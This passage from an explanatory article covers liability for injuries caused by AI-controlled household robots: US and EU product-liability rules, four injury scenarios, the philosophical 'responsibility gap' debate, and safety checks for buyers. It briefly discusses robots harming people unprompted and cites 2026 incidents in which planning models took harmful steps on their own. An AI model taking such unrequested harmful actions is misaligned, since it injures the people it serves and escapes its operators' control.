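Many states require an injured person who claims a design was unsafe to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Others ask, wholly or partly, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Showing an alternative design for a learned model could require expensive experts. But the owner may not need to do that, since she could argue that slower arms or a separate keep-out system would have prevented the injury.

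American courts have not settled whether software alone is a product, though the question matters less for software built into a robot. American law also has no general equivalent of the EU rule that keeps a maker responsible for software it can still update. But American claimants can obtain extensive evidence before trial, and juries can award very large sums, as one did to Robert Williams's family. Barez points out that courts in Britain, the EU and the United States have yet to test existing laws in cases where AI-controlled robots injure people.

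### Four blows, four claims

If a faulty sensor caused the blow in the kitchen, the owner has a strong claim against the maker in either system, because a robot swinging its arm at nothing is an obvious malfunction.

If an intruder caused the injury, the intruder is liable but may be impossible to find. Under the EU directive, a security flaw can make a robot defective, and a third party's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability. An American court is more likely to ask whether the maker should have foreseen the attack, and may decide that the intruder's crime broke the causal link between the flaw and the injury. In Europe, an owner who ignored a security update may receive less compensation, or none.

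Responsibility for misuse falls first on the person who gave the order. The estranged husband who made the robot strike has committed an assault, using the robot as a weapon. The maker may share liability if his login kept working after the owner removed it. In Gizmodo's *Who should pay when your robot breaks the law?*, the robot ethicist Patrick Lin argues that an owner who turns a robot vacuum into a weapon would be liable, rather than the maker, but adds that some people would expect the maker to have foreseen such tampering. The EU rules count foreseeable lapses, such as a user's inattention or a child's behaviour, as part of normal use, but deliberate violence is much harder to fit into that category.

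When a robot causes harm unprompted, the maker is the obvious defendant, because nobody ordered the harm or hacked the robot. The maker's best defence in Europe is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, though member states may remove that defence for some products. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew, and the maker must meet it for the whole period in which it controlled the robot. After the agent incidents of 2026, a maker would struggle to argue that nobody knew planning models could take harmful steps unprompted, but it might still argue that nobody could have found the particular weakness in its own model.

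### Is there a responsibility gap?

Compensation does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. Because nobody can fully predict a learning machine that keeps changing its own behaviour, he thought it would be unjust to blame its maker or operator. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

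Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers had warned that it might choose its own targets, and its commander did not control the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires somebody to answer for such deaths.

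Critics reply that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing exactly what will happen. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash even though he did not know whom he would hit. Similarly, a maker that cannot predict what its robot will do still decides how strong the robot's arms are, and weaker arms limit the damage it can do. This is a strong answer to Matthias, because the maker controls the strength of the arms even if it does not control the learned behaviour. The answer is weaker where the robot could cause harm with little force.

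Sven Nyholm gave another reply in 2018, arguing that robots act in collaboration with people and that responsibility belongs to those who set the robots' goals, supervise them and can change or stop them. That description fits a company that continually updates its robots better than it fits an owner, who can give orders but cannot inspect the model.

The law can also compensate people without finding anyone to blame. Strict liability already does this when an ordinary fault injures someone and nobody has been careless. John Danaher accepted in 2016 that compensation might work but warned of a "retribution gap", in which victims want someone punished and no one deserves it. The pressure to punish could then fall on a scapegoat, such as a junior engineer or the owner.

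*The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) recalls that the European Parliament warned in 2017 that ordinary liability rules fell short for robots that learn from their own experience. Parliament also suggested considering a special legal status for the most advanced robots, but the EU never adopted one. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability, then withdrew it in 2025. Criminal law still requires intent or another guilty state of mind, which is hard to find in anyone when a robot acts unprompted.

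The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Matthias suggested. In a household, it mainly concerns blame and punishment for harm a robot causes unprompted, and it arises only when the maker took reasonable care.

### What an owner can check

Before purchasing a robot, a buyer can ask whether the stop button cuts power to the motors or only signals the software, and whether the robot falls when someone presses it. The seller should be able to answer. The buyer can also compare robots' weights and maximum arm speeds, and ask which standard an independent laboratory tested the robot against. "Tested to ISO 13482" is more informative than "AI safety certified", though it does not guarantee that the robot is harmless.

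A buyer should find out how long the maker promises security updates, which functions work without the internet, and whether its employees can ever see through the cameras or steer the robot. In the EU, it also helps to know the importer's name, because the importer is liable alongside a maker based outside the EU. If no liable company in the EU can be identified, the seller becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) would keep consumer safety information on paper or on the product itself, so buyers may not have to look for it online.

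Installing updates promptly protects the robot and any later claim for compensation. A separate Wi-Fi network for the robot limits what an intruder can reach. After separating from a partner, or when a lodger leaves, the owner should remove that person's access to the robot the same day. She can also avoid giving the robot access to her email, bank card or door locks unless a chore requires it, and keep it away from knives, boiling liquids and strong cleaning products. Nobody should push a humanoid robot to see how it reacts.

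If the robot hurts someone, the owner should first get clear of it, stop it and deal with the injury. She can then disconnect it from the internet and photograph the room, but she should not reset it or send it back until an independent expert has copied its records. She should also ask the maker at once, in writing, to preserve the version of the model the robot was running.
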